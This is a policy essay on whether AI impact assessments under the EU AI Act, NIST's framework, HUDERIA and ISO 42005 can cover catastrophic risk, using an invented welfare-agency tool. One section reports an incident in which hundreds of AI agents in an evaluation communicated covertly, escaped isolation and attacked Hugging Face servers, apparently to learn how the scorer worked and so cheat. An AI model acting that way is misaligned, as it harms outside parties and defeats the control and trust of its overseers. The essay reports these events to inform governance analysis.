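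Article 27 requires the AI Office to produce a template for the assessment, which is still a draft. The European Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. The draft follows the six elements of Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice. Once the Commission adopts a final version, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

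### How organisations carry out a FRIA

Until then, agencies can use several unofficial methods. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out one for EU-funded research projects. The Commission's research department published it as ethics advice, not as official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed the method to be consistent with the AI Act. In the first stage, which covers planning, scoping and risk identification, the assessor describes the project and its setting and works out which rights it could affect and whose. In the second stage, risk analysis and management, the assessor judges how serious each risk is and decides how to reduce it. The document also includes separate questionnaires for researchers and their reviewers, along with a long annex of examples and a case study.

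The assessor rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method uses no numeric scores and does not average results across rights. Under Mantelero's method, a mild effect on privacy cannot offset a severe threat to life, whereas Canada's single total can hide a severe impact behind low scores elsewhere.

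The Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop tool in October 2026 that takes a similar approach. According to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, it rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Methods of this kind usually derive likelihood from how probable a harm is and how many people are exposed, and severity from how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Irreversible harm therefore gets some weight, but a four-level scale is too coarse to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in 1,000,000.

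*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases, supplies a questionnaire, and draws on international human rights standards as well as the AI Act. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it aims to turn the legal requirement into meaningful governance instead of a formal compliance exercise. CECU found that an earlier draft required a multidisciplinary group and documented reasons. This would help the official, who could consult a security specialist before deciding that a risk was too remote to include.

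The law itself is less demanding. According to the recitals, deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Article 27 also does not set a level of risk at which an agency must abandon a system. CECU notes in its comparison of existing models that the Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, includes an option to stop.

### A worked example

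Suppose a welfare agency uses the official's tool for disability claims. The entries below are invented but follow the six elements of Article 27.

| Element | An ordinary entry | Room for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process and purpose | The tool reads medical evidence and drafts a decision for a caseworker | It can record whether the tool can run code, release payments or reach other networks, but not what the model does for other customers |
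| (b) Period and frequency | Every working day for three years | Almost none, beyond showing how long the agency will depend on the tool |
| (c) People affected | Claimants, their dependants and people with rare conditions | It can include everyone who relies on the payments, but "the world's population" is hard to justify as a group that this use is likely to affect |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | Wrong refusals, discrimination and exposure of medical records | It can include a long failure of payments, but not a stranger's use of the same model to build a weapon |
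| (e) Human oversight | A caseworker checks each draft against the evidence | It can state who may suspend the tool and cut off its access |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs | Corrected decisions, back payments and a complaints office | It can include emergency payments and a shutdown plan for the risks under (d) |

The form can most easily cover a disaster that would reach claimants through the agency. If the tool could change payment records, a fault or an intrusion might stop income for hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them might die without food, heating or medicine. The agency can identify these people, describe how the harm would happen and prepare for it. It would still have to decide whether the harm was "likely" enough to include, but a cautious official would have good grounds for including it.

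A biological attack with help from the same model is much harder to include, because the attacker would not need the agency's tool and the victims would not be affected by the agency's use of it. This is the marginal risk problem again, this time in the legal wording. Point (f) would not help much, because a complaint procedure is of little use after a mass attack. The official's colleagues could reasonably leave the risk out and still complete every part of the form honestly.

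Loss of control falls between these cases. An AI agent that used the agency's network to attack a hospital would cause harm through the agency's use of the system, although the victims might never have claimed a benefit. She could add hospital patients under point (c) if the two networks were connected. If the agent could reach the open internet, the victims would be too varied for her to describe as specific groups.

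She would also depend on what her supplier knows. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, even if the model is open-source. Both companies risk fines for ignoring this duty. But the information goes to the software firm that provides the system, for its own compliance. The agency receives the instructions for use, which may contain little about dangerous capabilities unrelated to benefits.

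The agency's position would be worse if it adapted an ordinary chatbot for the job. Giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose could make the agency its legal provider, with all a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to share its documentation and explain the system's known failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 27 does not prevent the agency from attaching a page about risks outside the six elements. The Act puts separate systemic-risk duties on the developers of the most capable models, so they may still assess a weapons risk that the agency leaves out of its FRIA.

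### How well organisations assess rights now

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights studied how organisations were preparing for these duties. It conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Its researchers spoke to providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights these systems could affect.

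None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical performance, or legal and business risks, and some also looked for bias. Awareness of other rights was low. Interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk, and several believed the filter applied to their own systems.

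The sample is too small to show how common these problems are across the EU, and the timing partly explains them. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, soon after the Act became law, when many organisations were waiting for guidance. The interviews also ended before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (FRA, 2025). Several interviewees thought the Act would help them build better systems.

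Still, nobody in the sample had a structured method for assessing how their systems were already affecting people's rights, even though these organisations could ask claimants, students or job applicants and check past decisions. The study didn't cover critical infrastructure, so it offers no evidence on how well the exempt operators understand the harm their systems could do.

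## The view that these assessments exclude catastrophic risk by design

Training and better templates could fix much of what the EU agency found. On one view, though, even a perfectly completed assessment would leave out catastrophic AI risk, because it covers a single use of a system, the organisation completing it knows little about the underlying model, and some of the danger may arise before anyone deploys the model. "By design" here means that the gap follows from how the assessments work, whether or not anyone intended it.

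Much of the support for this view comes from legal and social research published between 2021 and 2023. The researchers were mainly worried about discrimination, privacy violations and other harms to rights, so applying their arguments to mass harm often means going further than they did.

### One use of a shared model

An impact assessment usually compares two futures. As Metcalf and colleagues explain, an environmental assessment estimates how much pollution a river will contain if a project goes ahead and how much it would contain otherwise. The difference is the project's impact. The benefits office can make the same comparison. With the tool, it decides claims faster and wrongly refuses some people, while without it, caseworkers decide more slowly and make mistakes of their own. But the general-purpose model exists in both futures, so buying the tool adds almost no catastrophic risk.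 An official who recorded no catastrophic impact would be applying the method correctly.

Metcalf and colleagues do not discuss general-purpose models or catastrophic AI risk, so this extends their account. They do observe that the harms of algorithmic systems are "dispersed and aggregate", which makes it hard to turn them into impacts that one organisation must answer for. When thousands of organisations share a model, each may add only a tiny amount of risk, but the total could be large.

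Suppose that 10,000 organisations deploy tools based on the same model. Each correctly judges that its own deployment has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the deployments fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

If 10,000 deployments each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade. Yet every office could honestly call its own risk negligible. Telling them all to be stricter wouldn't help much, because keeping the combined risk to one in a million a year would require each deployment's risk to be about 1 in 10 billion, and no official could tell that apart from one in a million.

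These numbers are invented, and the 1% figure assumes the failures are independent. This assumption is doubtful when the deployments share a model, because one flaw could make many of them fail together. In the table, each deployment's risk stays at one in a million and only the cause changes.

| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance that all 10,000 fail together | Expected failures a year |
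|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each deployment | About 1% | Practically zero | 0.01 |
| Half separate faults, half a shared flaw | About 0.5% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.01 |
| A shared flaw only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The offices would report the same number in all three cases. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, correlation makes a catastrophe less likely, since the yearly chance falls from 1% to one in a million. If society could absorb one failure but not 10,000 at once, correlation makes the catastrophe possible. Other offices and charities can step in when one benefits office stops paying for a month, but they would struggle if every office using the model stopped in the same month.

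The officials' mistakes may also be correlated if they all rely on the same developer's documentation. If they made their estimates separately, some would probably guess too high and others too low. If the true risk per deployment is 1 in 10,000 and disasters are independent, the chance of at least one rises to about 63% a year.

This arithmetic doesn't work for a biological attack. If 10,000 officials each recorded a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger would use the model to build a weapon, they would all be describing the same event, and adding up their answers would count it 10,000 times. The aggregation argument therefore works best for dangers that each deployment creates separately. Deployers can often do something about those dangers, which weakens the argument as an objection to AIAs. It still supports having someone add up the results across offices, since no single office can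 do so.

### What a deployer can know

Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact assessments depend on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. Firms therefore have some discretion in practice over the assessment, and regulators need their willing cooperation. Selbst is wary of relying on firms' good faith.

He was thinking of firms that assess systems they created. Such a developer may have the relevant information and a commercial reason to interpret it generously. A deployer such as the benefits office may be entirely sincere but lack the information. It hasn't seen how the developer trained the model, the full results of any tests for dangerous capabilities, or how other customers use it. The developer may have a good reason to withhold some of this, since a detailed account of how a model could help with a weapon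 might help an attacker.

Public agencies can struggle even with simpler software. Metcalf and colleagues cite work by Selbst on police technology, which found that the unpredictable process of buying software can leave agencies using systems they don't understand. A tool based on a general-purpose model adds another company to the supply chain, the one that trained the model, and the agency may have no contract with it.

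An office also cannot easily discover what its assessment has missed. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". To check whether an assessment covers the right harms, the office needs a reliable list of harms, but it produces that list through the assessment. In practice, the organisation answers only for the impacts it can foresee through its own process.

Their solution is to bring in different kinds of expertise, including that of affected communities, and to have an outside body that can demand changes. In an environmental assessment, for example, a chemist can explain how a toxin moves through groundwater and a clinician can explain what it does to the body. The benefits official might find a biosecurity specialist to play a similar role, but she would have more trouble getting the developer to take part. She would also have trouble drawing on affected communities, because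 no community has lived through an AI catastrophe and learned from it what claimants have learned from wrong refusals.

More information would not necessarily be enough. In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its impact on human rights in Myanmar, after critics accused it of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the resulting report mentioned genocide only twice, once regarding Facebook's removal of military officials from its platform and once regarding remedies for victims. It did not mention the refugee crisis. The consultants instead listed impacts on rights such as security and freedom of expression, including the possibility that Facebook would fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence.

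The refugee crisis was public knowledge by then, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. The consultants faithfully followed the established categories of human rights and produced a description far from what people had suffered. This is only one case, and a review of a social network after the event differs from an AIA. Still, if assessors could leave out a mass displacement that had already happened, it is hard to be confident that they would include a catastrophe that is still hypothetical.

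### Harm before deployment

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* points out that the timing of an assessment affects which impacts assessors focus on. An assessor working in advance has to rely on existing information, such as earlier uses of similar systems and measurements from test environments.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of impact assessment. The first, which Kaminski illustrates with Canada's, requires an organisation to produce certain documents before it can deploy a tool. In the second, as under the EU's data protection law, the organisation keeps assessing and reducing risks. Continuous assessment would help if the developer replaced the benefits tool's underlying model after launch. It would not address harm that occurred while the developer was training or testing the model, because the deployer would not yet have begun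 its assessment.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened during this earlier period. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the most detailed independent account. It reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

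METR and its partner, Redwood Research, had good evidence of how the agents behaved, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the material. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, and could redact non-public information from the report.

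The main source for those earlier incidents is OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI writes that the model mostly responsible was an internal research model it did not intend to release, and that it was running the evaluation with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. Agents had already found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training in May and June. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was.

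No outside organisation had deployed the research model. OpenAI could be considered the deployer because it was using the agents under its own authority, but Canada's directive exempts test environments, and the sensitive uses covered by Article 27 do not include cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, so a requirement to assess it before release would never have applied. Hugging Face had no reason to assess a system it wasn't using.

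The attack fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI says that the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The attack is relevant to catastrophic risk because the harm came before any deployer's assessment could apply. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, added that it might be the last warning shot. The incident was probably not isolated, since METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

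The case supports the argument about who does the assessing less well. OpenAI had all the access that a benefits office lacks but still failed to act on the early signs. Selbst suggests that regulators study how firms develop software and look for "pause points" at which firms can pass on information. The discovery in late May might have been a suitable point, although he was writing about AIAs in general, not about agents escaping during training.

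### The limits of risk regulation

Kaminski places impact assessments within risk regulation, which measures and reduces a technology's risks, usually on the assumption that people will use it. This approach is less suited to deciding that a technology should not exist. The benefits office can refuse to buy a tool, but it can't decide whether a developer should train the next model.

She also argues that risk regulation works best when regulators can quantify a harm, and copes better with known gaps in knowledge than with dangers nobody has thought of. AI systems are complex, especially together with the people who build and use them. She says this complexity makes unlikely and potentially catastrophic events more likely than with simpler technologies, although nobody can predict exactly what those events will be. This is awkward for AIAs because officials generally have to name an impact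 before they can rate it or plan for it.

Most of her examples of hard-to-quantify harms concern privacy, dignity and autonomy. The case for exclusion by design applies the same reasoning to mass death, which is easy to count afterward but has no reliable probability beforehand. Assessors may then leave it out for much the same reason that they leave out harms to dignity.

But Kaminski writes that risk regulation is "arguably well suited" to taking precautions against catastrophes. She objects that legislators have mostly chosen a "lite" version for AI, in which organisations largely supervise themselves. This version makes little use of bans or licences and neglects measures such as mandatory kill switches, emergency training and thresholds for shutting a system down. Her article is therefore better evidence of gaps in current laws than of inherent limits on what impact assessments can include.

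### What deployers can still assess

Defenders of AIAs can point out that deployers control much of what determines whether a dangerous model does damage. OpenAI's own response to the Hugging Face attack included stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, alongside work on the models themselves. A deployer makes similar choices about its own network. In his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than the research model. If the benefits tool ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the official would have good reason to check which servers it could reach, whether it could communicate with other agents, and who would notice if it did. She could check these things without knowing anything about the model's training.

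This reply is convincing for a tool with wide permissions, but it assumes that the office understands its own controls. OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated its agents, and a benefits office could just as easily make the same mistake when it writes "no internet access".

Some catastrophes would also depend on a particular use of AI. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust the chemicals at a treatment plant. The agent could not change the water supply without the project, so the danger would be part of the difference between going ahead and not going ahead. The company would also know more than the model's developer about the plant, its alarms and the number of people who drink the water. An assessment of this use would therefore be a suitable place to examine the risk.

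Article 27 might still not apply, because it exempts safety components in critical infrastructure. But legislators could remove that exemption without changing the rest of the assessment, while the weapons problem would be harder to fix. The claim that AIAs exclude catastrophic risk by design is therefore much stronger for misuse of a widely available model than for dangers that come from what a deployer connects the model to.

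The early stages of a gradual catastrophe, however, may look like the ordinary harms that assessors already record. Even the Myanmar assessment included the danger that accounts inciting violence would stay online. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military only after the refugees had fled. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to both the assessment and public pressure.

For assessments to give earlier warning, someone would have to compare many of them. A researcher might notice, for instance, that dozens of agencies were reporting weaker human oversight, or that they had all come to depend on one model and could fail together. Shared dependence on a model would be hard to find, because Article 27's six elements do not expressly include the underlying model's name. Canadian departments name the outside company that developed their system, but that may be the software firm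 that sold them the tool, so two departments could name different suppliers even though both tools ran on the same model.

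## The view that catastrophic-risk questions should be added to them

If deployers control a tool's permissions and network access, their assessments could cover both. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest proposal of this kind. Four researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then preparing a general framework for managing AI risks. NIST had named unlikely, high-consequence effects as a challenge but had given little detail on how to assess them.

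The researchers drafted short pieces of guidance that NIST could add to its framework. They argue that organisations have a selfish reason to consider harm to society, because it can reduce their sales, damage their reputation or expose them to legal liability. They also see no sharp conflict between addressing catastrophic risks and promoting fairness, since catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

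### What the Berkeley proposal adds

Under the proposal, an assessor considers reasonably foreseeable harm to individuals, groups, other organisations and society as a whole. Harm to society includes the loss of a critical infrastructure sector and damage to national security, democratic institutions or the environment. Barrett and colleagues write, "Do not only focus on what seem like the most likely scenarios." An assessor should also consider severe scenarios even if nobody can measure their probability yet. An organisation can enter these in a risk register, a list of risks that staff keep under review. The benefits official could then record her concern about the model without inventing a probability.

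With help from security staff, the assessor also lists ways attackers or ordinary users might misuse the system, and separates attacks on the system from attacks that use it against someone else. The organisation repeats the exercise at least once a year and names events that should prompt an earlier review, such as much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected.

Four factors then point to possible catastrophe for society:

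- The system could fail in many high-stakes settings at once, such as several essential services.
- Its harms could build up or compound across society, as when the same bias affects a large part of the population.
- It could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, as a general-purpose model does, or could help to improve AI systems themselves.
- It could pursue a badly specified goal, for instance by maximising a short-term measure that is a poor substitute for what people want.

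The assessor rates each impact on a five-level scale. Barrett and colleagues took the scale almost word for word from NIST's SP 800-30, a guide to assessing information security risks. They widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and put the four factors under the "high" level.

| Level | Expected effect on an organisation, individuals or society |
|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
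| High | One severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death, a life-threatening injury or the loss of one of an organisation's primary functions |
| Moderate | A serious effect, such as significant injury without a threat to life |
| Low | A limited effect, such as minor injury or minor financial loss |
| Very low | A negligible effect |

The threshold for "catastrophic" here is far below mass death. A fault that stopped benefit payments could rate "high" if one claimant died and "very high" if it had several such effects, which is the highest rating a pandemic could receive. The four factors help an assessor notice dangers to society, but they carry no points, and the proposal does not specify whether one factor is enough for a "high" rating. The scale measures only the size of an impact, so an organisation would still need a way to weigh severe but very unlikely impacts against others.

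### Platforms and end uses

Barrett and colleagues would vary the amount of work asked of organisations by type of AI system. They distinguish large multi-purpose platforms such as GPT-3, narrower applications that other firms build on those platforms, and small stand-alone systems. The benefits tool is one of the narrower applications. They expected a few parts of their guidance for platforms to apply to tools like it, with little effort.

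The platform developer would do far more. It would look for risks both before and after training a model, because unpredicted capabilities can emerge. It would also have red teams attack the model at length to find its weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues also suggest raising the computing power used in training by no more than about three times between steps, and estimating possible harm in deaths or lost years of healthy life. Unlike the five-level scale, such estimates could distinguish a scenario with ten deaths from one with a million.

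Some proponents would divide responsibility according to who has the information. Platform developers would assess dangers that arise early in development, rule out high-stakes misuses and tell their customers what they need to know. Organisations further down the supply chain would examine their own use of the model and request any information they lack. If developers cooperate, this division mostly answers the objection that deployers know too little about the underlying model.

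The proposal also lists attributes that should count as high-risk in advanced general-purpose systems, including the ability to send information out, for example by filling in web forms. That choice looks sensible after the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents had found ways to communicate and reach the internet. A benefits office could check for this ability in its own tool without knowing anything about biology or how the developer trained the model.

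### What a high rating leads to

A high rating mainly leads to more analysis and disclosure. By the time it deploys the system, the organisation reports the risk factors to the people who need to know, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It may also use the factors to decide which systems need an in-depth assessment. For advanced general-purpose systems, Barrett and colleagues suggest that organisations consider setting thresholds of unacceptable risk. For example, a developer might decide not to build an AI agent that can cause physical harm if there is a substantial chance it has the wrong goals and nobody can adequately detect or prevent this.

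Much of this advice begins with the word "consider". No rating on the Berkeley scale automatically stops a project or sends it to an outside body, so an official could rate the model's dangers "very high" and write a careful report, and her office could still deploy the tool unchanged. Canada's questionnaire covers a narrower range of harms but has stronger consequences, because a project at Level IV needs the Treasury Board's approval.

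### What became of the proposal

NIST released its framework in January 2023 without the four factors or the five-level scale. The Berkeley researchers revised their text the next month so that organisations could use it alongside the framework. They had also asked NIST for a general-purpose AI profile, which is a supplement that adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. A larger Berkeley group then wrote one itself, which became *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. In the 2022 proposal, such a profile was meant mainly for platform developers, so the group's later work moved away from the forms that ordinary deployers fill in.

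NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. According to the summary in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, it covers 12 risks, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The profile lists this danger, which worries the benefits official, alongside risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces a concept note, released in April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. That profile could help operators such as the water company that Article 27 exempts, though they would not have to use it.

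NIST was still revising the main framework in mid-2026. The White House had told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's website, a list that does not include catastrophic risk.

Some critics wanted NIST to do more than improve the form. Chaudhari warns in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* that the United States and China might rush to deploy AI cyberweapons without the necessary precautions. That danger comes from competition between states, so it would be hard to capture in an assessment of a single system, even with all of the Berkeley questions.

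### What NIST's framework already allows

An organisation can assess extreme harm without adopting the Berkeley proposal. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. In step Map 5.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact". It can draw on expected use, past uses of similar systems, incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. Most of this evidence is suited to assessing harms that have happened before.

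NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and warns that failing to measure a risk does not make it low. Canada's rule is close to the opposite, because an office that doesn't know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score.

Of the three general frameworks, NIST's has the firmest advice on when to stop. Where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and using the system until they have the risks under control. The meaning of "present" is unclear. If any chance of catastrophe counts, nobody could deploy an advanced general-purpose model. But NIST gives the advice alongside examples of harm that is imminent or already occurring, which suggests a more immediate danger than a one-in-a-million chance. NIST also declines to prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so each organisation must set its own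 limit.

The framework is voluntary, but it may still have some indirect force. Barrett and colleagues point out that insurers and courts could treat its use as evidence of reasonable care.

### HUDERIA and the international standard

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method with more questions about extreme harm. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation first gathers information about the system and its setting. If the risks justify it, the organisation then consults the people affected, examines the impacts in detail and plans how to reduce them. It rates each impact by how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how probable it is.

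The official could raise her concern under several HUDERIA questions. She would consider whether the tool replaces critical infrastructure, what opportunities it gives malicious actors, and whether someone could repurpose it. A set of "zero questions" helps an organisation decide whether to build or deploy a system at all, and one of them concerns "risks for misuse or abuse, including through deployment beyond its intended purpose". Another question is whether the system could add to wider harm in combination with similar systems, which at least raises the problem of thousands of small risks adding up.

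The early sorting stage is less suited to tail risks. If the impacts identified are "insignificant or unlikely", the organisation can decide the remaining steps are unnecessary. An official could identify a possible catastrophe, judge it unlikely and end the assessment. The zero questions also give weight to marginal risk, so the official may set aside the misuse of a model that outsiders can already obtain.

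Countries that have joined the Council of Europe's treaty on AI can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk.

In May 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, as guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation has to follow it only if a law, a contract or its own policy requires it to.

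In the final draft, ISO/IEC define a "sensitive use" as one that "can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, group of individuals or societies". The words "can" and "societies" allow it to cover an unlikely disaster. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is narrower, because it covers only what may result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". It includes a caseworker pasting medical records into the wrong tool, but not a stranger using the same model to plan an attack. The draft's heading "Actual and potential impacts" also became "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts" in the published standard, which gives an assessor less reason to include remote possibilities.

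The organisation decides which systems are "high-risk" enough to need a full assessment, and it sets its own thresholds and impact scales. But ISO/IEC handle updates better than Article 27. An organisation should consider reassessing a system before a change in its type, complexity or performance takes effect. The official would therefore have a clear reason to look at the benefits tool again if the developer replaced its model with a more capable one.

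### An illustrative set of questions

The following five questions, written for the benefits office, illustrate what a deployer might add to its assessment. No regulator has adopted them. The first two build on the Berkeley advice to limit a system's privileges and outside communication, and the third builds on NIST's advice to plan for failures in AI systems from other companies.

| Question | What the office could know | Answer that should change something |
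|---|---|---|
| 1. What can the tool do without a person's approval, such as release payments, run code or send messages outside the office? | Nearly everything, if staff check the permissions and test them | It can do more than its job requires. The office removes the extra permissions. |
| 2. Which critical systems can it reach, directly or through another network? | Most of them, with help from security staff | It can reach an essential service. The office isolates the tool or gets an outside security review. |
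| 3. Who can shut it down, how fast, and can the office pay claimants without it? | Everything important, after a rehearsal | Payments would stop. The office delays the launch until it has a working substitute. |
| 4. Which model does the tool run on, and who has read the developer's latest risk report? | The model's name and whether someone read the report, but not whether the report is complete | The report describes behaviour that matters for this tool. The office adds a safeguard or requests another model. |
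| 5. Could a stranger use the same model to cause mass harm without using this tool? | Very little | Usually none. The office records "unknown" and passes any new evidence to the developer and the regulator. |

The official could answer the first three questions in days or weeks with help from colleagues. These questions concern catastrophe only indirectly. A tool that can reach the payment system may never do any harm, but the office can discover that the connection is unnecessary without predicting a disaster.

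### Relying on the developer's documents

The fourth question is harder because the official has to trust what the developer has written. NIST acknowledges that a developer may not be open about the measures of risk it used, and that those measures may not match the deployer's. A report on the model also isn't a report on the benefits tool, which has its own claims database and permissions. If the software firm fine-tuned the model (trained it further for this job), the tool may have capabilities that the original model lacked. The official would then also need a report from the software firm.

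The public documents will probably be least informative about the most dangerous weapons risks. Barrett and colleagues reasonably advise developers to leave out details of misuse that would help an attacker, but a benefits office reads the same public version as everyone else. It could learn that the developer had tested for biological dangers and what the developer concluded, but it could not check the conclusion.

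A common documentation format would make it easier for an official to compare two models or notice a missing test, even if she could not judge the test itself. In July 2026 NIST published draft templates for public documentation of AI datasets and models, with comments open until 16 September, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST plans to submit a later version to a standards organisation.

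"Has someone read the report?" could also become a box that everyone ticks. A better version would require the official to name one finding and explain what the office did about it. For example, if the report describes a model that looked for ways around network restrictions during testing, she could have her security staff check for themselves whether they can reach the internet from inside the tool.

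### Whether the answers would change a decision

An extra question is worth its cost in staff time and attention only if some possible answer would lead the office to act differently. For permissions, this can happen even when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. In an invented example, removing the tool's power to release payments costs the office $20,000 a year in extra work and prevents a failure that would cost $500 million. The precaution pays for itself if the yearly chance of that failure is above:

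20,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

The official doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because either would justify the precaution. Her judgement is difficult only if the chance may be close to or below 1 in 25,000.

How a regulator adds the questions also matters. Suppose Canada gave each of the five questions three points, raising the maximum raw score from 169 to 184. A project that scored 30 on the existing questions and had the most worrying answer to every new one would score 45, or 24.5% of the maximum. It would still be at Level I, with no outside reviewer. A direct rule would work better, such as requiring an outside security review for any tool that can reach an essential service, whatever its total score. HUDERIA allows for such rules but leaves each country or organisation to write them.

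Such a rule would not make the fifth question useful to the office. Buying the tool adds almost no risk of a biological attack, so even a precise estimate of that risk would rarely change the office's decision. The same estimate could matter a great deal to the developer, which can restrict access to the model or decide not to release it.

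## The view that catastrophic risk needs a separate assessment by model developers

Some people conclude that deployers should assess how a model is used, while developers should assess the model itself. The benefits office would still examine its claimants, permissions and payment system. The developer would examine once whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so that thousands of offices would not have to guess.

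Suppose again that 10,000 deployments of one model each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a year. An office that cancels its tool lowers the combined risk by about one in a million. A developer that halves the chance in every deployment lowers the combined risk from about 1% to about 0.5%, a reduction roughly 5,000 times as large. The developer also knows roughly how many customers it has, and it can test the model before any of them starts an assessment.

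The EU has written this division into law. Public agencies will have to complete fundamental rights impact assessments from December 2027, while developers of the most capable models have had separate duties since August 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also contains both kinds of duty. Article 32 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Article 35 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI only to make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance.

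### The developers covered by Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. These methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, whereas a FRIA concerns only use.

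Under the definition of systemic risk reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society can count as a significant impact. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum probability.

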